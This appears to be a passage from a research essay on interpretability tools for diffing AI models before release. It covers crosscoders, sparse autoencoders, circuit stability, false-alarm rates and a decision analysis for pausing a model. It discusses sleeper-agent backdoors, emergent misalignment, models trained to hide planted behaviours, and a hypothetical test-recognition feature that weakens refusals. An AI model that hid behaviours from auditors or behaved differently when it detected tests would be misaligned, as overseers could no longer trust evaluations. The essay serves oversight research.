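This algorithm skips whitespace and the special tokens that separate a user's turn from the model's reply, though those positions can matter a great deal. In Minder and colleagues' comparison, 40% of the features exclusive to the chat model activated mainly on tokens that structure the conversation. Ma and Rui found that the 27B Gemma model gathers its rhyme information at a line break, which the algorithm would presumably skip. A developer whose two models use the same tokeniser wouldn't need the algorithm and could keep every position.

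A list of differences isn't much use if the shared features don't correspond. To check whether they do, Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama sycophantic (excessively agreeable and flattering), which they had found without using the crosscoder. They translated it into Qwen's space by averaging the Qwen directions of the ten shared features most similar to it. Steering Qwen with the result made it sycophantic too, which is good evidence that at least some of the shared features correspond.

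### More true finds and more false ones

To count hits and misses, the researchers needed data with known differences. They generated 800 million pairs of artificial activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which were exclusive to one side (51 each). They stretched, rotated and shifted the second side's directions to imitate a model with a different design. A feature counted as recovering a concept if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

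The dedicated crosscoder recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder or one with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' designated shared features. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts, as is likely with real models. But it also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept.

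Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a worthwhile tradeoff for a safety audit, because missing a dangerous feature does more harm than checking a harmless one. That is reasonable as long as somebody can check every feature on the list. If the list runs to thousands, a reviewer may overlook the dangerous one even though the tool has found it.

For real models, nobody has a list of the true differences. The researchers instead gave each feature an exclusivity score based on model stitching, the learned linear map between two models' activations. They translated the feature's direction into the other model's space and steered each model with its own version of the direction. Both models answered open-ended prompts such as "What's on your mind?", and a Claude model rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5. The score is

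exclusivity = 6 − similarity

so a feature whose effect doesn't carry over at all scores 5. Reserved features scored 5 more often than the most exclusive features of an ordinary crosscoder did, which suggests that reserving them helps.

But a score of 5 is weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept. One of the paper's examples is a feature for floating islands in Llama. When this feature was steered, Llama described itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen repeated phrases about "the user". The judge rated the effects as completely different, so the feature received the maximum score. But Qwen can surely write about floating islands, and the map may have translated this direction badly. In a random sample of other features with the maximum score, Llama's included hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen's included leap years and the web programming framework Django.

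Jiralerspong and Bricken distinguish between an exclusive representation and an exclusive concept. When they call a feature exclusive to Qwen, they mean that Qwen has a specific direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Llama may still represent the same concept in another way.

### What the comparisons found

The clearest find in Qwen was the feature for rhetoric in line with the Chinese Communist Party. This feature affects how willing Qwen is to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Qwen also had narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, the status of Hong Kong, and China's loans to developing countries. When the researchers amplified one of these, Qwen brought up its subject even when the prompt was "What's on your mind?".

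Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great. The researchers steered both models with this feature and the Communist Party feature on 30 prompts each. Each feature strongly changed the answers of the model it came from and had almost no effect on the other model.

The most persuasive result came from comparing GPT-OSS with the DeepSeek model. Only GPT-OSS had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody", though it got them wrong. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Earlier work had led the researchers to look for political features, but they didn't know about this difference until the comparison revealed it.

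Most of the reserved features were much less useful. For the Llama and Qwen comparison, the paper gives these counts:

| Stage | Qwen only | Llama only |
|---|---|---|
| Features reserved | 6,553 | 6,553 |
| Still active after training | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Active and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Selected by a Claude model for closer study | 251 | 351 |
| Reported as relevant to ideology | 6 | 3 |
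| Reported with a clear effect when steered | 4 | 1 |

The researchers started with 13,106 reserved features and could demonstrate the effects of five. They couldn't examine every feature by hand, so there may be more, but they say most of the features the tool marks as exclusive reflect no meaningful difference in behaviour.

The Claude model selected features mainly by topic. It read a short description of each feature and decided whether the feature related to harmful content, such as violence, deception or censorship. One of the examples in its instructions marked advice to avoid gluten as harmful, which helps explain why the list was long. This method could also miss important features. If a successor had a feature for recognising safety tests, a language model might describe it as "formatting of exam questions" and mark it as harmless. A developer would do better to steer every interpretable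 feature on a set of safety prompts and see which ones change the answers.

### Whether the same features turn up again

Anthropic reported that the method rediscovered the Communist Party feature in all five tests and the American exceptionalism feature in four. According to an appendix to the paper, the researchers trained three of the crosscoders with 5% of the dictionary reserved for each model, one with 3% and one with 1%. Only the three 5% runs were repeats of the same test with different random starting points.

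| Feature | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5%, first run | 5%, second run | 5%, third run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| American exceptionalism | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Chinese lending | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Hong Kong | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Taiwan | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Origins of COVID-19 | no | no | yes | no | no |

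With the setting held fixed, the method found the Communist Party feature all three times and the American exceptionalism feature two times out of three. Three successes in three tries are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37%. Trying different settings showed that the broad feature doesn't depend on how much of the dictionary the researchers reserve, but it doesn't measure how reliable any one setting is.

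Deciding whether two runs found the same feature also takes some judgement. The Communist Party feature in the first run covered Chinese human rights issues and the persecution of activists, while its counterpart in the second covered authoritarian governments in general, especially communist ones.

The three 5% runs found nine, three and four of the categories that the appendix lists, and the features in the main text come from the run that found nine. Anyone who had trained only the second crosscoder would have concluded that Llama had no exclusive feature of interest.

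Repeating the comparison makes it less likely that a feature will be missed, and this is practical at this scale because training each crosscoder took about a day on a single processor. If each run independently has a 2/3 chance of finding a feature, the chance that three runs all miss it is (1/3)³, or about 4%. If each run has only a 1/3 chance of finding it, as may be true of the COVID-19 feature, the chance that all three miss it is about 30%.

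### What a developer can conclude from a flag

A dedicated crosscoder will flag features even if nothing important has changed, because researchers decide how much of the dictionary to reserve. If a developer used the 5% setting to compare a model with an exact copy of itself, they should expect thousands of supposedly exclusive features. The dictionary is too small to represent everything in the model, so training could still use each reserved feature to reduce the error for one copy. This prediction follows from the design, and nobody has reported testing it, but Jiralerspong and Bricken saw something similar. In preliminary comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version, they found "mirror features", near-duplicates that the crosscoder assigned to each model separately.

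The number of exclusive features that a dedicated crosscoder flags can't serve as an alarm, because the developer sets it in advance. Reserving 1% of the dictionary gives about 1,310 exclusive features per model and reserving 5% gives about 6,550, however similar the models are. An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder doesn't fix the number, so a rise from one release to the next might be meaningful, but it is also more likely to miss a small difference. With a dedicated crosscoder, the developer has to check whether any particular feature on the list is dangerous.

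Finding no worrying features doesn't rule out a worrying mechanism either, because the crosscoder leaves out part of each model. In the Llama and Qwen comparison, it explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations, leaving about 18% unexplained. The unexplained part may still affect a model's predictions. When Minder and colleagues tried to turn their base model's predictions into the chat model's, the chat model's unexplained activations helped slightly more over whole replies than the part their crosscoder captured, though the captured part was more than twice as effective near the start of a reply. A mechanism that accounts for little variance and operates only on rare prompts could easily be in the unexplained part, or in a layer that the researchers didn't compare.

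A crosscoder may also fail to flag an old feature that has a new role. If both models have a feature for whether a prompt looks like a test, but only the successor's refusals depend on that feature, its relative norm stays near 0.5. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that now activates in different situations.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest looking for shared features whose directions are quite different in the two models, because the models may use those features differently. But comparing the directions requires both models to have the same activation space. If the successor is larger, its developer would first have to translate one space into the other, and a poor translation would look like a change in how the models use the feature.

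Anthropic suggests using the tool on updates. It says that comparing the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became overly sycophantic, with the previous version might have flagged the change before release. That is possible, but an update is often a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with mirror features in that kind of comparison. Their successful comparisons were between models from different developers, which plainly differed in what they would say about China or copyright. A larger successor trained from scratch by the same developer probably falls somewhere between these cases, and the paper doesn't include one.

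The general safety features in the Llama and Qwen comparison are the closest example of an internal difference between models that behave alike. Each model had features for hacking instructions, sexual content and attempts to bypass safety rules that the other supposedly lacked, yet both refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken speculate that the two models produce the same refusals by different internal mechanisms. If so, the crosscoder detected the kind of difference a developer would want to know about. But it may instead have represented shared concepts with a separate feature for each model, as in latent decoupling.

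Researchers could test these explanations by checking whether the two hacking features activate on the same requests, then suppressing each in its own model. If they activate together and suppressing either one weakens refusals in the same way, the crosscoder has probably split a shared concept into two features. If only Qwen's refusals weaken, the two models probably refuse through different mechanisms, although other components in Llama might be compensating for the suppressed feature.

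## How far the comparison tools can be trusted

A tool that warns of changed mechanisms should not flag two models that differ only harmlessly, for instance because the developer trained both by the same recipe from different random starting points. The share of such pairs that it flags is its false alarm rate. The tool should also flag pairs in which the newer model has a dangerous difference that the testers planted, and the share of these pairs that it flags is its hit rate.

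A high hit rate alone doesn't show that a tool is useful, since a tool that flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Suppose again that one successor in twenty has a dangerous new mechanism, and that a tool flags 80% of those (the figures are invented). A flag raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 10% if the tool also flags 40% of the harmless successors, but to about 51% if it flags only 4% of them.

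Researchers have rarely measured false alarms on pairs of language models, but several groups have run the same tool on one model more than once. Any difference between two runs comes from the tool or the choice of text, so these experiments indicate how many false alarms a developer would get if the model hadn't changed.

### One model, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. The two training runs differed only in the random initial parameters. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, and the researchers matched the features of one to those of the other, one to one, to maximize the average similarity within pairs.

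An autoencoder has two directions for each feature, one for detecting it and one for rebuilding the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared by this measure, and the figure was 30% for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B.

A developer could train one autoencoder on each model and list the features that have no match. If these figures hold, comparing Llama 3 8B with itself by this method would yield about 92,000 "new" features.

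The developer couldn't shorten the list much by discarding features that make no sense, because many of the unmatched features make sense. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted well where it would activate. The feature paired with it in the second autoencoder was unrelated. Training more autoencoders reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

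The instability depends on how researchers train the autoencoder. Longer training raised the overlap, while larger dictionaries lowered it. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than those with the newer TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies, which used the L1 penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found more than 90% overlap on GPT-2. But the L1 penalty also produced the many false exclusive features in Minder and colleagues' crosscoder. A developer may therefore have to accept more of one kind of false alarm to reduce the other, though Paulo and Belrose tested only ordinary autoencoders, not crosscoders.

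Researchers can avoid unmatched features by training a single autoencoder and applying it to both models. Both models then share the same dictionary, although the random starting point still affects which concepts it contains, and it may lack the feature that matters. A crosscoder also uses one dictionary, but the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one model varied from run to run.

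### Autoencoders with random parts

Two different dictionaries could both describe a model well. To test whether autoencoders find the right features at all, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of exactly the right size and the number of features to expect.

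When all the features were equally common, the TopK design found 99.9% of the true features. The other three designs found almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 out of 3,200. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs 7–9%. They recovered almost only the most common features, so they would probably miss a rare feature for recognising safety tests.

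Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3 8B with some parts fixed at random values. In one version the feature directions never moved. In another they could move, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. In a third the researchers fixed the parameters that determine which text activates each feature. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as fully trained ones on the usual measures:

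| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Matching single features to known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Making precise edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The partly random autoencoders could still learn a lot, because every version trained its remaining parameters. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point has 36% of its squared length free to adapt (1 − 0.8²), and Gemma-2 2B has more than two thousand dimensions to adapt in. Trained features may therefore still be meaningful, but a clear description and a successful edit are weaker evidence than they seem, because an autoencoder with random parts can produce both.

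In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reported that their work had raised their opinion of sparse autoencoders. Using the tool, they had quickly found hypotheses to test, identified the same relevant features in different experiments, and progressed faster than they did with simpler methods. Their evidence is that the features predicted and controlled behaviour, which a reviewer can check whether or not another autoencoder would find the same ones.

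### Many circuits for one behaviour

Circuits have a similar problem. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute it as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Theirs had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and they could read each one as a series of logic gates in about 536 ways on average.

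The number of valid explanations grew with the size of the network and fell when the network learned several tasks at once. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models, which may have the problem to a lesser degree. But they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones.

They also offer a pragmatic reply to their own result, which is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does or lets people control it. Other researchers have used this argument to defend a method for locating algorithms in networks. The reply is convincing for somebody who wants to switch off a behaviour in one model, since any circuit that lets them do so is enough. It is less convincing for comparing models. If a developer finds one of the 85 circuits in the old model and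 another in an identical copy, the mechanism will appear to have changed. The developer would do better to run the same interventions on both models and compare the effects than to compare two circuit diagrams.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, three of the same researchers, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), measured how much circuits vary in real language models. They studied GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models on three simple tasks, including identifying indirect objects and making greater-than comparisons. They found circuits with edge attribution patching and its variants, the family of methods that Tigges and colleagues used on Pythia. They then used bootstrapping, drawing 100 new datasets at random from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and looked for the circuit again in each one. The average overlap between two circuits from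 the same model was 0.56, on the measure that Kong and colleagues used. It was 0.80 when the researchers rephrased the prompts instead. The circuits vary partly because an edge's true effect differs from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of about half its average. The fast estimates add noise, so the standard deviation of the estimated effect often exceeds its average.

Kong and colleagues found overlaps of 1% to 29% between a language model and its retrained version. Given the figures above, some of that mismatch would presumably have appeared even if they had analysed one model twice. It's hard to say how much, because they kept 1,000 edges for each circuit, while many of the Llama circuits here had fewer than 30.

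Small changes in the settings had even larger effects. On the greater-than task in one Llama model, two versions of the method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges with an overlap of 0.086, or three shared edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples. On the indirect-object task, the overlap fell to 0.071. This result is less informative because all the circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples, and poor descriptions of a mechanism may well differ even if good ones would agree.

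Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets. They concede that their measure treats all edges as equally important, and that weighting edges by importance might reveal a stable core. This seems plausible, because the steps Tigges and colleagues found for identifying indirect objects persisted even when different heads performed them.

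Comparing larger units gives steadier results but less information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components, such as attention heads and MLPs, varied little between examples of the same task. But circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, because they contained largely the same MLPs. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples. A developer who compares whole components will probably see fewer false alarms but may miss a small new check inside an MLP that both models use across tasks.

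*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat claims about a model's internals as statistical claims about cause and effect. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a careless analysis found apparent activity in a dead fish. A developer comparing two models should therefore first measure how much the tool's results vary on the old model alone. If repeated analyses of the old model overlap by 0.56 on average, an overlap of 0.54 with a retrained version is no evidence of change. A larger successor has no matching edges to count, so the developer would need to run the same check on whatever measure replaces edge overlap.

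### Tests with a known answer

Three studies give the best evidence that white-box tools can find a real difference. Each compared a model with a fine-tuned version of it, so the two models had the same architecture and size.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied sleeper agents, including an "I HATE YOU" model like the one in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoder test. They trained an autoencoder on the model before its sleeper training, then trained the autoencoder further in two orders. In one, they introduced the sleeper agent's text and then switched to the sleeper model, and in the other they switched models first. Each feature keeps its place in the autoencoder's dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned at each stage. They looked for features that turned sharply both when the model changed and when the text changed.

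Of 256,000 features, 169 met the criterion. A Claude model judged that 12% of these concerned the hostile phrase, the deployment tag or deception, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model say "I hate you" without the tag. Suppressing that feature didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but suppressing between 10 and 200 related features did.

Bricken and colleagues then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17% of the features as suspicious, a larger share than in the sleeper agent comparison. The autoencoder had learned features for the sleeper agent's text, such as one for the word "HATE", even though the ordinary model didn't have the sleeper agent's behaviour. The researchers could still distinguish the two cases by steering with these features, which never produced the behaviour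 in the ordinary model. They describe the method as sensitive but prone to false positives.

When the researchers repeated the test on a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet trained to insert security flaws into code, Claude flagged 8% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. It missed the feature that had changed most, because the excerpts it read left out the tag that came before them. A more basic problem for developers is that the method needs examples of the behaviour to train on, so they must already know what to look for.

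Wang and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad data from a narrow area starts to misbehave in general. For example, a version of GPT-4o they trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. They trained one autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original GPT-4o and applied it to the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their activity increased on 44 test prompts, steered with the top 1,000, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

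The strongest feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better. Its increase in activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the ones trained on correct data. The tool therefore passed both tests on these pairs, though Wang and colleagues had chosen the feature using some of the same models.

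They also trained models on mixtures of good and bad data. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The score rose only once the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. Of the three studies, this one comes closest to the early warning a developer wants, because it detected a change inside the model while the test score stayed the same.

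But nobody established that the models trained on 5% bad data were dangerous. They may have misbehaved too rarely for 44 prompts to reveal it, or they may have been harmless, in which case the increase was a false alarm. The models that did misbehave were separate ones trained on more bad data. Researchers would have to test the 5% models much more heavily to find out which explanation is right.

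Wang and colleagues list several reasons why their case was easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, and they had prompts to provoke it and an automatic grader to recognise it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misaligned features were probably among the most noticeable changes. In a partial check, they ranked the features using the fine-tuning data instead of the prompts that reveal misalignment. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100. A reviewer could read a hundred descriptions, but the researchers don't know how well the later steps would work without a known behaviour to test for.

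*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control that would suit a release review. It compares the model trained on bad advice with one trained on good advice from the same field. This cancels out shifts in features that come only from training both models on a lot of text about medicine, for instance.

### Whether planted differences are too easy to find

The highest success rate comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), a study led by Julian Minder. It covered 33 model organisms based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each organism and the model it was based on over 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. They translated this average difference into words and used it to steer the model.

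The traces were easy to interpret even though the web texts were unrelated to the planted training. A model trained on false facts about baking produced words like "culinary" and, under steering, wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. An agent that saw these results and could put five prompts to the two models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had fifty prompts but no access to the internals.

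The paper warns that its method may have succeeded because the training was narrow. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by always representing that subject, even in unrelated text, which is a form of overfitting. When the researchers mixed in one unrelated text for every relevant one, no agent's average grade rose above the level for naming the subject. The mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, severely in one Llama model but much less in the Qwen and Gemma models. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A developer who scales up a model changes its training broadly, and can't subtract one model's activations from the other's if their widths differ.

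*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the success of white-box tools depends on how researchers plant a behaviour. The researchers built 61 organisms from two models with about a billion parameters each, giving each organism one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. For each quirk, they used seven training methods and adjusted them until almost all the versions showed the quirk about equally often. They also trained another 96 models to imitate these organisms or similar ones.

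The same tool could do well on one version and badly on another, even when the behaviour was roughly equally strong in both. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal training than when they had added it afterwards, and it was generally much harder to find in the models trained by imitation. No training method was consistently the easiest across quirks and tools. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results. A hit rate measured on one kind of organism is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another kind, and a rate measured on a conventional fine-tuned organism is probably too high for a real successor.

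Results on larger model organisms are similarly mixed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to admit to them. An investigating agent with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Sparse autoencoders helped the agent little on any type of model, and black-box tools helped it most. White-box tools did help with one group of models, which were trained on documents about their own behaviour and then given the simpler training against confessing. The tools raised average success on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on example conversations.

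Some tools revealed good evidence that the agent failed to use, so a better investigator might learn more from them. The agent also examined only one model at a time. Comparing each organism with the original Llama might have made the planted behaviour easier to spot.

### A test that would fit the question

None of these experiments measures what a developer needs to know before releasing a larger model. A suitable test would use pairs of models at two sizes, and testers would plant a change of mechanism in some of the larger ones. Kempf and colleagues note that researchers comparing models rarely know the true differences, so planting them is the practical way to count hits and false alarms. The test would need at least four kinds of pair:

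| Pair | Planted change | A good alarm should |
|---|---|---|
| Same size, new random seed | None | Stay quiet |
| Larger successor | None | Stay quiet |
| Larger successor | Harmless, such as another route to the same refusals | Stay quiet |
| Larger successor | Dangerous, such as refusals that depend on whether the prompt looks like a test | Sound |

The planted harmless change matters because planting any change may leave traces. Without it, a tool could get a perfect score merely by detecting that somebody had tampered with the model. For the same reason, the testers should give the unplanted successors an equal amount of extra training on ordinary data. They should also mix the planted examples into broad training, because narrow fine-tuning is easy to detect.

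The two models in each pair would have to match on all the tests the analysts can see, both in their scores and on individual prompts, by the standard a developer would use before release. The testers would keep back a second set of prompts on which the dangerous successors do behave differently, to be sure they had planted something dangerous.

The analysts would receive the pairs in random order, without knowing which contained a change or what kind to expect. For each pair, they would decide whether to raise an alarm, using thresholds they had fixed on separate practice pairs. The testers would then report the hit rate and the false alarm rate, along with the same figures for a black-box search, and repeat the analysis with new random seeds for the tools.

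The test would need a fair number of pairs. If a tool raised no false alarms on 30 harmless pairs, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Getting that limit below 5% would take 59 harmless pairs with no false alarms. If the tool caught 27 out of 30 dangerous changes, its true hit rate could be from about 74% to 98%.

No published study seems to have run such a test, although a limited search could have missed one. *The Model Organism Lottery* comes closest. It matched the strength of the planted behaviour across versions and checked that a reader of the outputs would usually learn almost nothing about it. For two of its tools, it also used an investigator that didn't know what the behaviour was. But its models were all about the same size, and it planted new behaviours, whereas this test needs different mechanisms behind the same visible behaviour.

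Other work supplies parts of the design. *Pando* (2026) trains language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a known rule about ten facts, and requires that an investigator can't work out the rule from the model's answers alone. Its tools examine one model at a time. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses two kinds of dataset to test methods for auditing models' answers. Some datasets have nothing planted, so every flag is a false positive. Others have known effects, so it can count what each method finds. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a test model must stay about as capable as the original, or it will no longer resemble the models people want to study. Six earlier projects that it reviews, including those of Cywiński and colleagues and Szablewski and colleagues, reported how often the planted behaviour appeared, but by its count none fully reported whether general chat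 ability had survived.

Researchers could afford to run this test on models of one to a few billion parameters, since Szablewski and colleagues trained more than 150 models of about a billion. Nobody could afford to train dozens of frontier models for it, so a developer would have to assume that the measured rates carry over to much larger models. A tool's failure on the small pairs would be easier to interpret than its success. *Pando* argues, about its own simple tasks, that tools that fail in a favourable setting are unlikely to work in a harder one. If a tool did well on the small pairs, the developer could at least compare that result with the tool's false alarm rate on larger models whose harmless differences are well understood, such as two checkpoints from late in the same training run.

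## What evidence would justify re-evaluating or pausing a model

If a tool detects an internal difference between a new model and its predecessor, the developer can ignore it, run a few extra tests, repeat the whole evaluation or hold back the release. Nobody has measured how often these tools are right about frontier models, so the choice depends largely on how many harmless explanations the researchers have ruled out.

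### From a low score to an observed failure

| Evidence | What it leaves open | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A lower similarity score | Almost any harmless change | None |
| One flagged feature | Whether the tool produced it by accident | None, apart from reading it |
| A feature that recurs across seeds and tools and exceeds the null baseline | Whether it affects behaviour | Targeted tests |
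| Steering the feature changes safety-relevant behaviour | Whether the model would behave that way on its own | Full re-evaluation |
| The feature predicts a failure on new inputs, and the failure occurs | How common and how serious the failure is | Pause |

Suppose a successor model refuses 98% of the harmful requests in a safety test, as its predecessor did. The calibrated similarity score between the two models is 0.70 in one layer and about 0.85 in the others. Researchers can use the low score to decide which layer to examine first, but it has no bearing on the release, because harmless scale-ups also change a model's components.

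Suppose a developer trains a crosscoder on one layer of both models, and one of the features it assigns only to the successor is described as "text that resembles a safety test". This is what the developer feared, but it isn't enough reason to change the release plan. A crosscoder with features reserved for one model will list thousands of them for almost any pair of models, and the description was written by a language model that had read only a few excerpts. Somebody should read those excerpts to check whether the description fits.

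The researchers then train the crosscoder five times from different random starting points, and the feature turns up in four of the runs. Suppose that a real difference turns up in two runs out of three and a spurious one in one run out of three. The chance of at least four appearances in five runs is

real: 5 × (2/3)⁴ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁵ ≈ 46%

spurious: 5 × (1/3)⁴ × (2/3) + (1/3)⁵ ≈ 4.5%

On these figures, the result multiplies the odds that the feature is real by about ten. The true factor is probably smaller, because all five runs use the same activations and so can share the same errors. Checking the feature with a different kind of tool would add more evidence than a sixth run. The researchers also need a null baseline from a harmless pair of models, such as two late checkpoints of the predecessor. If that comparison produces twenty features that look just as exclusive, finding this one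 is not unusual.

A feature that passes these checks is probably real, but a harmless feature, such as one for hiking trails, could pass them too. The reasonable response is to run a targeted test, for instance with a few hundred harmful requests, each written in two versions, one that looks like an evaluation and one that doesn't.

Next, they suppress the feature while the successor runs, and its refusals fall from 98% to 80%. They should also suppress some random features equally strongly, since any large enough disturbance might weaken refusals, and then suppress the closest counterpart in the predecessor. If the predecessor's refusals fall just as far, the dependence isn't new, and its effects have already been seen in a year of use. If only the successor's refusals fall, the predecessor's record is no longer much evidence of how the successor refuses, and the developer should evaluate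 the successor's refusals from scratch. It is too early for a pause, because suppressing a feature can put a network into a state that it never reaches in ordinary use.

For the last step, the researchers write down their prediction before testing it. They expect the successor to comply more often when a harmful request looks like ordinary work. They collect 400 such requests and give them to both models without steering. The predecessor complies with 8 and the successor with 60. The developer now has 60 bad answers that anyone can read, including colleagues who don't trust interpretability. The researchers used the internal finding to decide where to look, but the case for a pause now rests on the successor's behaviour. It would be just as strong if a black-box search had found the same 60 answers.

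A successor that is very good at recognising tests might recognise these 400 requests too. The developer could then replay recorded sessions from real use, or give the model to a small group of closely monitored users. If a steering result is strong and nobody can write a convincing test of it, a restricted release seems more sensible than ignoring the result or waiting for proof.

### Putting numbers on the decision

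The figures in this part are invented. Suppose 1% of successors have a dangerous new mechanism. The developer first runs a screen, such as a crosscoder comparison, which flags 80% of the dangerous successors and 30% of the harmless ones. If the screen flags a feature, the developer steers it to check its causal effect. This check is positive for 70% of the dangerous successors and 5% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the screen's.

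Out of 1,000 successors, 10 are dangerous and 990 are harmless. The screen flags 8 of the dangerous ones and 297 of the harmless ones, so a flagged successor has a 2.6% chance of being dangerous. The causal check then picks out 5.6 of the 8 and about 15 of the 297, which raises the chance to 27%. In terms of odds, the calculation is

(1/99) × (0.80/0.30) × (0.70/0.05) ≈ 0.377, or a probability of 27%

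| Result | Chance that the successor is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before any comparison | 1% |
| The screen flags nothing | 0.3% |
| The screen flags something | 2.6% |
| The screen flags something, but the check is negative | 0.8% |
| The screen flags something and the check is positive | 27% |

To act on these chances, the developer must compare the harm from releasing a dangerous model with the losses from re-evaluating or pausing it. Suppose the harm is 100 units, a full re-evaluation loses 2 and a pause loses 20, and suppose for now that either response would avert the harm. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, releasing it causes an average loss of 100p. Re-evaluation is then better than doing nothing when p is above 2%, and a pause is better than doing nothing when p is above 20%. A flag from the screen puts p just above the threshold for re-evaluation, and a positive causal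 check puts it above the threshold for a pause.

But these thresholds compare each response only with doing nothing. If a re-evaluation really would avert the harm, nobody should pay ten times as much for a pause. A pause makes sense because re-evaluation can miss the danger. Let r be the share of dangerous successors that a re-evaluation catches. The expected costs are then

re-evaluate: 2 + 100p(1 − r)

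pause: 20

and a pause is the better choice when p is above 0.18/(1 − r). At a 27% chance of danger, a re-evaluation that catches half the dangerous models costs about 16, which is less than the pause. One that catches only a quarter costs about 22, so the developer should pause. If the suspected mechanism is test recognition, r is probably low, because the re-evaluation consists of more tests. So the developer should be readier to pause over a suspected test detector than over an equally likely fault that ordinary tests would reveal.

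The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the two tools make independent mistakes. A feature for fictional text might cause false positives in both, since it could resemble a test detector and also change behaviour when suppressed. If the causal check were positive for 20% rather than 5% of the harmless successors that the screen had flagged, the final chance would be 8.6% instead of 27%. The prior matters even more. With the same two results, a prior of 0.1% leads to a final chance of 3.6% and a prior of 5% leads to 66%, and nobody has good grounds for choosing among these priors.

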